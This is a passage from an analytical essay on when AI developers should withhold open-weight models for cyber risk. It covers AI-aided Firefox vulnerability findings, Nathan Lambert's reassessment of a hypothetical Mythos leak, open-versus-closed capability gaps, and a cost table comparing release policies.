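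The $1,000 excludes more than $100,000 the team spent on experiments and a realistic test environment. A similar amount spent on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the team reported it. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall. Their experiment shows that an open model could have supported serious attacks that autumn, but not that anyone used one this way.

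#### Lambert's reconsideration

Nathan Lambert had long been sceptical of warnings about open models, but in his newsletter article *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in Interconnects, he admitted that an open model at the level of Mythos was a more nuanced case than earlier scares. A few weeks before the October disclosures, he went further and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, he wrote, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He expected such a leak to cause more security incidents, but he thought it would accelerate risk rather than produce a step change.

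On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by this but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had described the danger in measured terms. He still thought finding a flaw was only one of several steps towards harm. In the Firefox case, an attacker would also need people to visit the malicious page.

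What followed GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence about a leak in April, because partners in Project Glasswing had been using Mythos Preview to find flaws before the release. Attackers who got a similar model in April would have faced defenders who had not had that head start. Fasano and colleagues put the delay before a comparable open model at about five months. On Epoch AI's combined cyber index, GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. That is at the upper end of the four-to-seven-month gap that UK AISI had measured. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in showing that its caution paid off, but the point about the head start doesn't depend on its motives.

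Two months without an attack are also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. In the example of the twenty groups of attackers, publishing the weights added an expected 0.18 attacks a year, or 0.03 over two months, so there would be about a 97% chance of seeing no added attacks in that time. The same two months are much stronger evidence against the prediction Lambert was answering, that open models would soon cripple essential infrastructure.

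The events of October 2026 therefore do not establish that a developer stopped too late. The wave of discoveries would probably have happened without open weights, and it is unclear how much open models contributed to actual attacks. The events do show how little time defenders have once a flaw or its fix becomes public.

### Ways to act in time

A developer worried about acting too late can move its trigger earlier, release in stages, or withhold by default until it has shown that a model is safe. Each option also delays or blocks harmless models.

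The simplest change is to set the trigger earlier. Suppose each new model represents two months of progress. A six-month margin would hold back about three harmless models before the first dangerous one, and a ten-month margin about five. The developer gets more time but must decide with weaker evidence, because the danger it is trying to predict is further away.

With staged release, a false alarm usually delays a model's release instead of preventing it. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, but this stage was short. Within five weeks of Axios' report, CAISI had published an assessment of GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, and Irregular's results came six weeks after that. A restricted stage protects the public only if it lasts until the tests are finished and the developer is prepared not to release the model more widely.

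If models are withheld by default, unclear evidence or a slow assessment would delay a release instead of letting a dangerous model through. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that regulators could eventually decide whether to authorise high-risk models. If tests did not show that a model and its safeguards were acceptably safe, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. A developer could adopt the same rule for itself.

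The rule needs a standard for showing safety. Vaccaro and colleagues warn against treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety, and recommend testing whether the effect lies within limits set in advance. If the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues carried over to real attacks, hosted access would meet this standard. Open weights would not, because the range of plausible effects extends past the limit set for them in the example of the twenty groups. A developer that withheld by default could then offer hosted access but not publish the weights.

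To see how the losses add up, suppose developers build 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous. Releasing a harmless model brings a benefit of one unit, and a three-month delay loses a quarter of that. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 99 units with open weights and nine with hosted access, as in the earlier calculation of expected losses.

| Policy | Dangerous models released | Harmless models withheld | Harmless models delayed three months | Cost of withholding and delaying harmless models | Total loss, open weights | Total loss, hosted access |
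|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trigger | 6 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 602 | 62 |
| Earlier trigger | 2 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 222 | 42 |
| Staged release | 1 | 4 | 76 | 23 | 122 | 32 |
| Withholding by default | 0.2 | 32 | 48 | 44 | 64 | 46 |

With these numbers, withholding by default is the worst policy for harmless models but the best one for open weights. For hosted access, staged release is better, unless releasing a dangerous model is more than about 26 times as bad as withholding a harmless one. That threshold depends on the error rates, and nobody has measured the real ones.

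The table also gives every harmless model the same value. Withholding one that defenders urgently need could do much more than one unit of harm. When Hugging Face was under attack, the safeguards on closed models hindered its defence and an open model helped. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* uses this case to argue against the idea that closed models are the safe ones. Small developers may also be unable to pay for the evidence that a strict default requires. A developer or regulator could reduce these problems by exempting models clearly weaker than those already public, and by reviewing withheld models as defences improve.

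Withholding by default is harder to apply to methods, because no test can show that a method will be safe in every model that others build with it. Taken literally, the rule would end most publication of AI research. A developer could apply it only to methods that save a lot of compute or give models new abilities, and set an expiry date based on how long others would take to discover the method. A false alarm would then delay a useful paper by, say, a year instead of keeping it secret indefinitely.
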